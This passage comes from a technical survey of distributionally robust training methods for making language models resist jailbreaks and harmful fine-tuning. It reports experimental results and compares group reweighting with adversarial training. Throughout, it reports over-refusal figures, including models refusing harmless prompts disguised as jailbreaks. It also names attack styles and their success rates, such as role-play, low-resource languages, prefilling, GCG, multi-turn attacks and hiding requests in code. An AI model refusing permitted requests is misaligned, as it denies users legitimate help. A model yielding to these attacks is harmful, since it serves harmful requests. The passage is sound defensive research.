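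$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell] = \sum_g q_g L_g \le \max_g L_g \qquad \text{for every mixture } Q = \sum_g q_g P_g$$

A bound on the worst group's failure rate is useful when traffic changes. If a model fails on 1% of plain harmful requests, 2% of translated ones and 3% of role-play ones, it fails on at most 3% of any mixture of the three, so the developer doesn't need to predict how popular role-play will become. The bound also covers prompts that nobody has collected, if they come from the same group distributions. But it applies to the true group losses, so the developer has to check it on held-out prompts.

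The bound covers only mixtures of the listed groups. If attackers start to spread a harmful request over several messages, no mixture of single-message groups describes the new traffic, so the failure rate on it could be 3% or 100%.

Reweighting also does not protect against an attacker who chooses among the members of a group. Suppose the role-play group has 1,000 equally likely prompts and the model fails on 30 of them. Group DRO's worst case puts all the weight on this group but keeps its prompts equally likely, so the failure rate is 3%. An attacker who sends only those 30 prompts succeeds every time. When a group's failure rate is 3%, a subset that makes up a share $s$ of the group can have a failure rate of up to $3\%/s$. The model could therefore fail on 30% of the prompts in a tenth of the group while the group's overall failure rate stays at 3%.

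An attacker doesn't need to know which prompts work. If each attempt independently has a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one of fifty attempts succeeds is 78%.

A developer could limit this kind of selection by splitting the groups more finely. With one group per prompt, the worst case is the worst single prompt in the data. This removes the problem for collected prompts but still doesn't cover new ones.

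Jo and colleagues showed that the people in a group can change enough to reduce accuracy even without an attacker. They trained models on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, without any blond men who wore glasses, then tested them on blond men who did. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the original data, while its average accuracy was 92.4%, compared with 92.6%. The group label was the same in training and testing, so a developer who checked only the list of groups would not have noticed the change.

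The effect was smaller on their other data sets. On coloured digits, rotating the smallest group's test images by 90 degrees lowered worst-group accuracy from 73.1% to 65.9%. On Waterbirds, after they corrected some mislabelled species, worst-group accuracy fell from 94.1% to 91.7% when they trained on one family of waterbirds over land and tested on another.

### Letting the training examples move

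Under a different measure of distance, the Wasserstein distance, the opponent can change the examples themselves. Kuhn and colleagues describe two distributions as piles of sand. The distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where the work depends on how much sand moves and how far (some versions add a power and a root).

Suppose the fifth prompt in the table is a distance of 2 from the fourth. An opponent with a budget of 0.1 can then move 5% of the total weight from the fourth prompt to the fifth, since $0.05 \times 2 = 0.1$. This raises the average loss from 0.55 to 0.675. With a budget of 0.5, the opponent can move all of the fourth prompt's weight to the fifth, which raises the average loss to 1.175.

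Even a small Wasserstein budget allows new prompts. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) notes that a Wasserstein ball of any positive size includes distributions that give some probability to any outcome, so long as all distances are finite. In a small ball, a distant prompt gets very little weight. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) points out that measures such as KL divergence compare only the probabilities on the points and ignore how close the points are to each other. KL-DRO therefore makes no distinction between a copy of a training prompt with one comma added and a jailbreak in another language if neither is in the data.

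### How this leads to adversarial training

The opponent now has to search over all distributions near the data, which sounds much harder than choosing $n$ weights. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, made the problem manageable by charging the opponent for movement instead of limiting it. With $c(z, z_i)$ as the cost of changing example $z_i$ into $z$, and a price $\gamma$ per unit of cost,

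$$\sup_{Q} \big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] - \gamma W_c(Q, P_n) \big\} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n \sup_{z} \big\{ \ell(z) - \gamma\, c(z, z_i) \big\}$$

The left side is a search over distributions, and the right side is a separate attack on each training example that looks for a nearby input with a high loss. The two are equal because the penalty for moving probability mass applies to each bit of mass separately, so the opponent does best by moving each bit to wherever the loss minus the penalty is highest.

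In the four-prompt example, changing the fourth prompt into the fifth raises the loss by 2.5 and incurs a penalty of $2\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is below 1.25, the opponent makes the change and the fifth prompt enters training. Otherwise, the opponent leaves the fourth prompt unchanged or changes it into some other prompt.

The resulting algorithm is very similar to the gradient-based adversarial training described earlier, except that the attacker is penalized for each change instead of being held to a fixed limit. Sinha and colleagues measured that training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods at the time.

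Their version adds a guarantee. If the loss changes smoothly with the input and $\gamma$ is high enough, the penalised loss has a single peak, so gradient steps find the true worst case and not just a bad one. They also derived a certificate. With high probability, the loss under every distribution within a Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of the true population is at most

$$\gamma\rho + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sup_z \big\{ \ell(z) - \gamma\, c(z, z_i) \big\} + \varepsilon_n$$

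where $\varepsilon_n$ is an error term that shrinks as the sample grows. Unlike the mixture bound for group DRO, this covers distributions with inputs that belong to no listed group, as long as they are close to the population.

However, the guarantee has little practical value for jailbreaks, because a high penalty $\gamma$ allows only small changes and jailbreaks often change most of a prompt. Sinha and colleagues say their bounds may be too large for security-critical uses. Once $\gamma$ is low enough to allow large changes, gradient steps are no longer guaranteed to find the worst case, and in their image experiments the method did worse than other defences against large perturbations.

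*Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* (Staib and Jegelka, 2017) connects ordinary adversarial training to Wasserstein robustness for a fixed limit on movement. Ordinary adversarial training lets the attacker move each example by up to $\epsilon$. This moves the whole distribution by at most $\epsilon$, so a Wasserstein opponent with the same limit could make the same changes, and the Wasserstein worst case is at least as bad as the one in adversarial training.

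Unlike the ordinary attacker, the Wasserstein opponent can share its budget across examples. With four prompts and a limit of 0.1, the ordinary attacker can move each prompt by 0.1. Under the sand-pile distance, the opponent could instead leave three prompts alone and move the fourth by 0.4. Other versions of the distance, with an exponent $p$, penalise long moves more heavily. At $p = 2$ the fourth prompt could move by only 0.2, and at $p = \infty$ no prompt can move by more than 0.1. Staib and Jegelka proved that at $p = \infty$ Wasserstein DRO and adversarial training have the same worst case.

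Group DRO and adversarial training are therefore both forms of DRO, with different ambiguity sets. CAT, which moves each prompt's embeddings by a small amount, is only roughly DRO with $p = \infty$, because its attacker aims for one particular harmful answer and a few gradient steps may not find the worst perturbation. Hu and colleagues, who showed that DRO over single examples can select the same classifier as ERM, explain that DRO with divergences such as KL guards against adversarial reweighting, while DRO with Wasserstein distance guards against adversarial examples.

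Training against a theoretically stronger opponent doesn't always produce a more robust model. When Staib and Jegelka tested models on handwritten digits, the one trained with ordinary multi-step adversarial training resisted attacks best, ahead of those trained with their own DRO methods. They suggest that their algorithms may not have found the best solution, or that making a model resist the shared-budget opponent may increase its losses on single-example attacks.

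### What is a small change to a prompt?

Moving examples helps only if the distance measure places dangerous prompts near the collected ones. Images have a fairly natural measure, because a tiny change to each pixel leaves the picture looking the same, but text has no equally obvious one.

One way to measure the difference between two prompts is to count the words changed. "How do I open my safe?" and "How do I open her safe?" differ by one word, but a model might reasonably answer the first and question the second. Translating either prompt into French changes every word but keeps the meaning. A limit on changed words would therefore include some prompts that need a different answer and exclude many that need the same one.

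Distance between embeddings is easier to work with because gradients apply directly. But a translation or a long role-play story is far from the original request in embedding space, which is consistent with CAT's weakness against model-written rewordings.

Jo and colleagues measure distance in the network's last hidden layer, just before the final classification, where similar vectors should stand for similar content. This helps with images of the same kind of object, but a small radius around a plain request may not reach a disguised version that works as a jailbreak. If the two requests had nearly the same vector in that layer, the model would give nearly the same output and refuse both, so a successful jailbreak must be some distance away.

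These methods also assume that the correct output stays the same when an input is altered. Jo and colleagues rule out any change of label, and refusal training does something similar when it pairs an altered harmful prompt with the original refusal. If the radius is wide enough to include harmless requests, the model learns to refuse those as well. This may be one reason adversarial training often increases over-refusal, although no experiment described so far isolates this effect.

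For safety, the most useful measure of distance between prompts would be small whenever two prompts make the same harmful request, however different their wording. Nobody has a formula for such a distance, but a language model can reword a harmful request, as in MixAT.

### Reweighting groups whose members can also move

Several recent papers combine the two kinds of set. In a hierarchical ambiguity set, the opponent chooses the mixture of groups and can also shift the distribution within each group:

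$$\Big\{ \sum_g q_g Q_g \;:\; q_g \ge 0,\; \sum_g q_g = 1,\; W(Q_g, P_g) \le \epsilon_g \text{ for every } g \Big\}$$

This set is the same as group DRO's if every $\epsilon_g$ is zero. Konti and colleagues train on it by repeating three steps. They alter each example to raise its penalised loss, raise the weights of the groups with the highest losses on the altered examples, and update the model.

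Jo and colleagues use almost the same loop, but their attack is one gradient step on the last-layer vector. They set each group's radius to $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of examples, so a group of 100 gets ten times the radius of a group of 10,000. Smaller groups get a larger radius because a small sample is more likely to misrepresent its group.

On the shifted CelebA test, this method raised worst-group accuracy from group DRO's 59.8% to 72.1%, while average accuracy fell by about a point. The gain is large, but 72.1% is still well below the 90.4% it reached without the shift. Apparently the perturbations covered only part of the difference between faces with and without glasses. All of these tests used images, and Jo and colleagues leave text for future work.

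Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, have since applied the idea to language models. They start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, and add three protections: reweighting groups, perturbing the prompt's embeddings, and allowing for some incorrect preference labels. They trained small models on a data set about emotions, sorted the examples into six groups by clustering, and measured how often each model preferred the right answer in its worst group.

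| Worst-group accuracy, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Different group proportions | Prompts with synonyms swapped in |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| Group reweighting only | 76.8% | 78.3% |
| Embedding perturbation only | 80.4% | 81.1% |
| All three protections | 81.7% | 82.6% |

Perturbation did better than reweighting on reworded prompts, as the theory would predict. It also did better when only the group proportions changed, which is more surprising because group DRO is designed to handle that shift. Perhaps the perturbations reduced overfitting more generally. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from one very small model, synonym swaps are much milder than jailbreaks, and preferring the right answer isn't the same as refusing a harmful request.

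Hierarchical methods also don't help a developer who wants to avoid using an attacker, because their protection against new inputs comes from a perturbation step that is a gradient-based attack. The group weights then determine how much each attacked example counts.

### A missing guarantee doesn't mean a missing effect

The support argument describes the distributions in the training objective. It doesn't describe what the model does after training. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that improves one answer can change thousands of others. With a small learning rate $\eta$, one training step changes the loss on a new prompt by approximately

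$$\Delta \ell_{\text{new}} \approx -\eta \sum_{i=1}^n q_i \, \nabla \ell_i \cdot \nabla \ell_{\text{new}}$$

Each dot product measures whether an update that lowers the loss on training prompt $i$ also lowers the loss on the new prompt. The new prompt has no weight of its own, but the weights $q_i$ still affect its loss.

In the four-prompt example, suppose the dot product with the fifth prompt, the uncollected jailbreak, is 0.1 for each of the first three prompts and 0.8 for the fourth. The weighted sum is 0.275 with equal weights and 0.52 with the tilted weights from the table, so the tilted weights make the loss on the fifth prompt fall almost twice as fast. But if the dot product for the fourth prompt is −0.4, the loss on the fifth prompt rises with either set of weights, and eight times as fast with the tilted ones. Upweighting a hard prompt can therefore help or harm on new prompts,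 depending on its dot product with them.

There is evidence that reweighting can help with inputs that are not in the training data. Group DRO improved results on Waterbirds and CelebA photographs that were absent from training, although they came from the same groups as the training photographs. Zhang and colleagues found that adding KL reweighting to the adversarial training methods CAT and CAPO usually lowered the success rates of text attacks, even though both methods train only on perturbed embeddings. They still warn that reweighting hard examples gives no guarantee against attacks that differ substantially from those in training.

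Statistics can provide a weaker guarantee. Kuhn and colleagues review results in which the worst case over a small divergence-based set gives an upper confidence bound on a fixed model's average loss over the true population. The bound covers new examples even though the set may contain none, because the new examples come from the same source as the old ones. Prompts from ordinary users may come close to meeting that condition, but attackers' prompts don't, because attackers choose prompts on which the model fails.

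Adversarial training can also leave prompts out of its objective. If the attacker can move each of the four prompts by at most 0.5, it can't reach a fifth prompt that is at least 2 away from all of them, so protection on that prompt depends on generalisation, as it does with KL-DRO. A language-model attacker can reach much further, but only to prompts that it is likely to write, and nobody can list those in advance. DARWIN's success against MAGIC's defenders shows how much MAGIC's own attacker missed.

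## What has reweighting achieved in safety training?

Only a few experiments have reweighted safety data without also training against an attacker's prompts, and most used small open models from 2023 and 2024. They are the best evidence on how much the choice of weights matters when the set of prompts is fixed.

### Training on the prompts that fail most often

Gupta and colleagues ran the cleanest test of upweighting hard examples in refusal training. They sampled 64 answers to each jailbreak prompt and measured the prompt's difficulty as the share of answers that at least two of three judge models labeled harmful.

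Gupta and colleagues dropped 2,607 of the 5,000 prompts because Llama 3 8B never answered them harmfully, which left nothing to correct. They also dropped five that it always answered harmfully, because the method trains the model on its own safe answers and these prompts had none. Most of the remaining 2,388 prompts weren't very hard. The model answered harmfully at least 80% of the time on only 115 of them, and less than 10% of the time on just over half.

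They then trained one model on the hardest half of this pool, starting with the hardest prompts, and another on a random half. This is an extreme form of upweighting, in which some prompts get a weight of one and the rest get zero. Each prompt had the same target answer in both runs, so any difference between the two models had to come from the choice and order of prompts. Both runs made a single pass through the data. They also trained a control model on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts.

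In a second pair of runs, Gupta and colleagues alternated the harmful prompts with harmless ones that were written like jailbreaks and paired with helpful answers. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. ASR is the share of held-out WildJailbreak prompts that drew a harmful answer, and "disguised" prompts are harmless ones that look like jailbreaks.

| Training data | 8B: ASR | 8B: disguised prompts refused | 8B: plain harmless prompts refused | 3B: ASR | 3B: disguised prompts refused | 3B: plain harmless prompts refused |
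|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary harmless prompts | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% | 11.8% | 17.6% | 4.1% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% | 0.9% | 91.4% | 43.5% |
| Hardest half + disguised harmless prompts | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
| Random half + disguised harmless prompts | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

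Without the harmless prompts, selecting by difficulty hardly mattered. The two halves gave nearly the same ASR on the 8B model, and the random half did very slightly better on the 3B model. The models had learned to refuse almost anything that resembled a jailbreak, so there were few successful attacks left for better selection to remove.

When the training data included the harmless prompts, training on the hardest half cut the remaining attack success rate by about 35% on the 8B model and by half on the 3B model. It also made the models refuse far more of the disguised harmless prompts. On a second set of such prompts, the 8B model refused 51.2% after training on the hardest half and 39.8% after training on the random half. For the 3B model, the figures were 72.5% and 54.5%.

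Training on hard prompts makes the model refuse more, but a developer can get a similar effect by using fewer harmless prompts. A rough calculation suggests that hard prompts have a slight further benefit. A straight line between the results of the two 8B models trained on the random half, one with harmless prompts and one without, gives a refusal rate of 58% on the disguised prompts at an ASR of 5.1%, while the model trained on the hardest half refused 49%. For the 3B model, the same calculation gives 75%, against an actual 66%. However, real mixtures between those two points might do better than the line, and Gupta and colleagues used a single random seed, so this advantage could easily disappear in a repeat.

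Training the 3B model on ordinary harmless prompts alone cut its attack success rate from 20.1% to 11.8%, so part of its improvement did not come from training on jailbreaks. On another set of harmful requests, however, the same training raised the rate from 8.0% to 10.6%.

The tests were also fairly easy to pass. They used fixed prompts, the main set came from the same collection as the training data, and the same judges scored both difficulty and results. The model answered each prompt once, with random sampling turned off. A prompt that draws 6 harmful answers in 64 samples would usually pass such a test, but someone who asked it 20 times with sampling on would have an 86% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

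Dropping the five prompts that always worked made little difference in this experiment, but a model that learns only from its own safe answers can't learn from a jailbreak that works every time. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a stronger model could write the missing safe answers, which the target model would then put into its own words.

### Group DRO against harmful fine-tuning

*Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) applied group DRO itself to safety data, to keep later fine-tuning from undoing a model's safety training. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. A customer may include harmful examples on purpose, but even harmless data can weaken refusals. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters rather than the wording of a prompt, so a defence against it may do nothing against jailbreaks.

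Chen and colleagues formed the groups by simulating the attack. They fine-tuned a safety-trained model on general instructions with 10% harmful data mixed in, and checked repeatedly whether its answers to the original safety prompts had turned harmful. They labeled a prompt "vulnerable" if its answer turned harmful at least once, and "invulnerable" otherwise. The same prompts tended to be vulnerable whatever task they fine-tuned the model on. This matters because a provider doesn't know in advance what its customers will upload.

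They then repeated the safety training from the start. One training step works as follows.

1. The program picks one of the two groups at random, using the current group probabilities, and draws a batch from it.
2. It shifts the model's parameters $\theta$ a small distance $\epsilon_g$ in the direction that raises that group's loss fastest. This imitates the damage that a customer's fine-tuning might do.
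3. It combines the loss before and after the shift:

$$f_g = (1-\lambda)\,L_g(\theta) + \lambda\,L_g(\theta + \epsilon_g)$$

4. It applies the usual group DRO update to the group's probability $q_g$, with $f_g/q_g$ in place of the loss. Dividing by $q_g$ compensates for the fact that the program seldom picks a group with a low probability.
5. It undoes the shift and updates the model to lower $f_g$.

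During training, $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, so the model first learns to refuse and then learns to keep refusing when its parameters shift. Shifting the parameters may also help the reweighting work. Chen and colleagues made five passes over 2,000 examples, which could reduce the ordinary loss on both groups to almost nothing. The loss after the shift can stay high for longer, so the two groups' losses can still differ.

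They fine-tuned each finished model on one of four tasks, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. They then gave it 1,000 unseen harmful instructions and measured its harmful score, the share of answers a moderation model flagged. After ordinary safety training, a Llama model with 7 billion parameters averaged 34.5% across the four tasks. With the new method it averaged 24.8%, and with three earlier defences it averaged between 31.3% and 34.8%.

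The gain ranged from 12.9 percentage points when the customer's task was classifying film reviews to 3.4 points when it was following general instructions. The method also lowered the score from 23.1% to 12.4% when the film-review data contained nothing harmful. On Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered the score from 33.1% to 22.1%, even though Chen and colleagues reused the groups they had worked out on Llama. These are clear improvements, but a model that gives harmful answers to a quarter of harmful instructions is still unsafe.

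Chen and colleagues also ran ablations, removing or changing one part of the method at a time, which show where the gain came from. These ablations appear to use the film-review task, on which the full method scored the same 20.0%.

| Version | Harmful score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 32.9% |
| Full method | 20.0% |
| 10% of examples swapped between the groups | 21.1% |
| No groups | 26.4% |
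| Fixed weights, in inverse proportion to group size | 28.6% |
| Vulnerable group only | 29.3% |
| Invulnerable group only | 34.0% |

If the version without groups still shifts the parameters, the improvement comes about equally from the shift, which lowers the score by 6.5 points, and the groups, which lower it by another 6.4. Neither ablation table includes group DRO without the shift, so it is unclear whether reweighting would have helped on its own.

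Training with fixed weights did worse than training without groups, and so did training only on the vulnerable examples. The benefit therefore depended on adjusting the weights during training, which fits what Sagawa and colleagues found on sentence pairs. Swapping a tenth of the examples made the results only slightly worse, which is encouraging for developers because their group labels will rarely be perfect.

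Even this method relies on a simulated attack to form its groups, but the provider runs the simulation once, before the final round of safety training. That round takes about 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary safety training, and under an hour for a model of this size.

### Robust preference training has other targets

Researchers have used DRO more often in preference training, but mostly to handle changes in users or tasks. Group Robust Preference Optimization (Ramesh et al., 2024) gives more weight to the group whose preferences the model fits worst.

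*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* proposes two methods that don't use groups. KLDPO weights each pair of answers by its loss, as in KL-DRO. WDPO approximates Wasserstein DRO by penalising losses that change sharply when the input changes slightly. In one test, the training preferences mostly favoured answers that expressed fear, and the test preferences shifted gradually towards anger. Ordinary preference training performed worse as the preferences shifted, while both robust methods stayed stable. Other tests varied the qualities that a scoring model rewarded, such as honesty or coherence.

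In *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026) reweight parts of a single answer. Their method, DRTO, splits each answer at words the model was unsure of and gives more weight to the segments with the highest loss. It raised accuracy on a set of difficult mathematics problems from 18.0% to as much as 22.4%. They also tested it on a Spanish translation, a changed prompt format and several sets of programming problems. They list the lack of guarantees against adversarial safety failures as one limitation.

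Jian and Yang's TPO method includes Group Robust Preference Optimization as a special case. When the group proportions changed, Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy on the worst group was 83.4% both with and without that special case's weights. When Jian and Yang swapped the preferred and rejected answers in some of the training data, TPO generally withstood the change better than ordinary preference training did.

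The main experiments on KLDPO, WDPO, DRTO and TPO show that DRO can make preference training less sensitive to ordinary changes in the data, such as shifts in users' tastes. None of them included jailbreaks, so they don't show whether DRO helps against users who search for prompts that make the model fail.

### Weighting the words of a refusal

Another way to reweight is to keep every training prompt and change how much each word of the answer counts. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, did this with a method called W-DOOR. In ordinary training, every token of a refusal counts equally. W-DOOR gives token $y_t$ the weight

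$$\beta_t = \left( \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid \text{context})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid \text{context})} \right)^{1/\tau}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $\pi^*$ is a copy that has already had preference training on safe and harmful answers. At the setting they used, $\tau = 5$, a token that is 32 times as likely under the copy as under the original gets a weight of 2. A token that is equally likely under both gets a weight of 1. In practice, words such as "cannot", which turn an answer towards refusal, tend to get high weights.

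W-DOOR calculates its weights by comparing two other models, not from the loss of the model being trained, so it isn't a form of DRO. It is closer to training with fixed importance weights that developers choose in advance.

The method also has two parts that don't use weights. The training data includes prompts followed by the opening words of a harmful answer, which teaches the model to stop partway and refuse. A separate loss term makes complete harmful answers less likely. Zhao and colleagues call the version with only these two parts DOOR, so the difference between DOOR and W-DOOR is the best measure of what the weights add. The table gives attack success rates.

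| Attack | Llama 3 8B: original | DOOR | W-DOOR | Gemma 2 2B: original | DOOR | W-DOOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling (attacker supplies the start of the reply) | 54.7% | 5.5% | 3.4% | 34.6% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| GCG (optimised suffix) | 30.7% | 9.3% | 9.3% | 19.0% | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| AutoDAN (automated, readable prompts) | 19.8% | 9.5% | 8.8% | 9.8% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Multi-turn conversation | 52.1% | 48.9% | 44.7% | 55.4% | 52.5% | 34.7% |

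Most of the improvement on the first three attacks came without weighting. Adding the weights changed those success rates by about two points at most. Weighting helped more against multi-turn attacks, lowering their success rate by another 4 points on Llama and 18 on Gemma.

Even so, multi-turn attacks still succeeded on 45% of requests to the Llama model and 35% of those to Gemma. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this is because the training data contained no long conversations. Reweighting the words of existing answers can't add them. A publicly released version of Llama 3, which its developers had trained to disrupt its internal representations of harmful content, did better in this test. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 21.3% of the time and GCG 4.5%. The model was much weaker against prefilling, which succeeded 33.8% of the time.

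The weights may also have increased over-refusal. On XSTest, the Llama model's refusal rate was 40.7% with DOOR and 44.0% with W-DOOR. These figures are hard to interpret because the original model refused 40.9% of prompts in this test but only 2% in *MixAT*'s evaluation. XSTest also contains 200 harmful prompts, and if Zhao and colleagues counted refusals of those, some of the increase may come from correct refusals.

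### Fixed data against unseen attack styles

The best evidence that a developer does not need an attacker comes from a method with no explicit weights. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) collected 2,949 harmful requests and rewrote them in 20 known attack styles, such as role-play, questions in the past tense and requests for a technical report. They trained on six broad topics and 11 styles and tested on three other topics and the nine remaining styles, so every test prompt combined a topic and a style that were both absent from training.

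The researchers trained four models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 7 and 72 billion parameters. They ran the training prompts on each model and kept only those that drew an unsafe answer. They paired each unsafe answer with a safe one that another model had written, which gave between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs per model. They then used ordinary preference training to make each model favour the safe answers.

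Training a model only on prompts it failed is a simple form of hard-example upweighting, because prompts it already handles get no weight. Unlike the method of Gupta and colleagues, this approach can use a jailbreak that works every time, because the safe answer doesn't have to come from the model itself. But Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues didn't compare these prompts with a random selection, so we don't know how much selecting failures contributed.

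Training lowered the attack success rate on the unfamiliar prompts by 10 to 30 percentage points. For three of the four models, most of the gain came from the first 2,000 pairs, while Qwen 2.5 7B kept improving steadily with more data. Model family made more difference than size. After 1,000 pairs, the smaller Llama model was already safer than the largest Qwen model. Training cost about $3 for a small model and $20 for a large one, far less than R2D2.

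Together with the gains Wu and colleagues got from fixed data, this is good evidence that models can generalise from old attacks to new ones. It supports replacing the attacker in the training loop more than replacing red teaming altogether, because all 20 styles came from earlier research on attacks. The test also used fixed prompts that were not adapted to the trained models. The judge model, Llama Guard 3, agreed with human raters on about 78% of answers, so small differences between models mean little.

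Over-refusal stayed fairly steady for three of the four models, but Llama 3.1 70B, the safest after training, refused more than 20% of harmless prompts once it had trained on nearly 4,000 pairs. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also tried much larger training sets on two of the models. With 50,000 examples, Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 35% of one set of harmless prompts and 70% of a harder set, while Qwen 2.5 72B barely changed.

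Those prompts sound harmful but aren't written like jailbreaks. Gupta and colleagues found by far the most over-refusal on harmless prompts written like jailbreaks, and the fixed-data model in the *MAGIC* experiments had the same problem. The models in this experiment may therefore refuse more harmless requests than the published figures suggest.

For the same reason, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues' advice not to mix harmless data into this kind of training is questionable. They give it because every mixture they tried left the model more open to attack. Gupta and colleagues also saw attack success rise when they added harmless prompts, by 2 to 6 points, but refusals of disguised harmless prompts fell by 22 to 49 points. Unlike Gupta and colleagues, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues mixed in general preference data, not disguised prompts. A developer who cares about over-refusal as well as attacks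 has more reason to follow Gupta and colleagues.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also varied the number of topics and attack styles in the training data. More variety helped in some cases, but not significantly, and the number of examples mattered more. If adding styles makes little difference, reweighting them might not help much either, although they didn't test this.

The attack styles that worked best also differed from model to model, even within the same family. Chen and colleagues could reuse their vulnerable group on another family of models, but they were measuring which refusals a model forgets during fine-tuning. A developer who wants to group jailbreaks by difficulty will probably have to test the model first.

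## Who decides what the groups are?

Group DRO needs a group label on every training example before training starts. In Waterbirds the labels were obvious because the dataset combined two known features, the bird and the background. A harmful prompt has many features that could define its group, such as its topic, its language, the underlying request or how that request is disguised. The developer has to choose among them, and group DRO then responds only to differences between the chosen groups.

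### The same failures under different labels

Suppose a developer has 100 harmful requests, half about fraud and half about weapons, and writes each in four ways. The table shows how many versions a hypothetical model answers harmfully.

| Topic | English, plain | English, role-play | Swahili, plain | Swahili, role-play | All versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud (50 requests) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 24 of 200 (12%) |
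| Weapons (50 requests) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 24 of 200 (12%) |
| Both | 0 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 48 of 400 (12%) |

If the developer groups by harm category, the model fails 12% of the time in both groups. If their losses are also equal, group DRO does not change the group weights. Grouping by attack form gives failure rates of 22% for role-play and 2% for plain prompts, and grouping by language gives 22% for Swahili and 2% for English. Only groups that combine attack form and language isolate the Swahili role-play prompts, on which the model fails 40% of the time.

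Grouping by underlying intent puts the four versions of each request together, which makes 100 groups of four. If the 48 failures are all on different requests, the model refuses three versions of each of those requests and answers the fourth. None of the other groupings reveals this inconsistency. But group DRO weights all members of a group equally, so three-quarters of the extra weight would go to versions the model already refuses.

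Making a separate group for every combination of labels produces tiny groups. With 14 harm categories, six attack forms and ten languages there are 840 groups, so 20,000 prompts would average about 24 per group. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that a few upweighted examples don't cover the variety within a group, and that groups shrink further with each extra shortcut. Small groups also make it hard to tune the training. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared group DRO with other methods on image datasets with very few minority examples, and the validation sets contained too few of these examples to choose settings reliably.

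### Attack forms come from earlier attacks

A developer can take harm categories from a usage policy and languages from a list of users' countries, but can usually list a form of attack only after someone has used it.

Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, collected attack tactics from real chatbot conversations. They started with single-turn conversations that a moderation tool had flagged, and kept about 16,850 prompts that drew harmful answers from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of these prompts and listed 35 tactics by hand. GPT-4 then labelled the tactics in every prompt and named new ones. They grouped the resulting 105,438 instances into 5,688 clusters by similarity of definition. Samples of 500 prompts from three public safety-training datasets contained only 66 to 84 clusters each.

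Nobody had asked these users to attack a chatbot, so the list goes beyond what hired testers thought of. It still depends on people having searched for failures, and it leaves out tactics that the moderation tool missed or that need several turns. The prompts also fit poorly into group DRO, which usually assigns each example to one group, because each prompt used about six tactics on average. Even creating one group for each pair of the 5,688 clusters would produce about 16 million groups.

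In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) started from a much shorter list, with 14 harm categories from existing safety standards and six attack methods from published papers. A language model playing invented characters wrote the harmful requests. Their program then disguised each request with the six methods, picked one version at random, and kept it if it got past Llama 3.1 8B.

They also tested training on only one attack form. The underlying requests were the same in each run, and ASR here counts only answers with the highest harm score. Training on past-tense rewrites alone cut the ASR from 41% to 12% on a past-tense test but raised it from 44% to 49% on a test that used invented personas. Training on all six methods cut the two rates to 3% and 9%. Similarly, a model trained on only two harm categories did somewhat better on those two and worse on the others.

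The hardest form also varied between models. Hiding a request in computer code worked 64% of the time on Qwen2.5 7B but 5% on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, while Mistral 7B was weakest against personas. Group DRO can adapt to such differences but not to a form missing from the data, and Wu, Mao and colleagues expect new jailbreak methods to fall outside their list.

### Inferring the groups from a model

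A developer without group labels can try to infer the groups. Just Train Twice uses the examples that a first model gets wrong as a rough substitute for the neglected groups. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced GEORGE, which trains an ordinary classifier and takes the vector that its last hidden layer computes for each example. GEORGE then splits each class into clusters of similar vectors and uses these as the groups.

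On four image tasks, GEORGE cut the error rate of the worst true group by an average of 22%, while group DRO with the true labels cut it by 51%. Standard clustering methods often missed small clusters, which are frequently the ones a model handles worst, so Sohoni and colleagues made more clusters than they needed and filtered out the spurious ones. Delzer and Bender automatically clustered explanations of the model's decisions instead, but found that this worked poorly with complex features and very uneven groups.

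Clusters of safety prompts may also reflect who collected them. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) studied classifiers of malicious prompts built on Llama 3.1 8B's internal features. A simple classifier could identify a prompt's source dataset from these features 96.6% of the time. Removing the directions that best predicted the source raised performance on one held-out dataset by 21 points and lowered it on another by 34, so the source and safety signals partly overlap.

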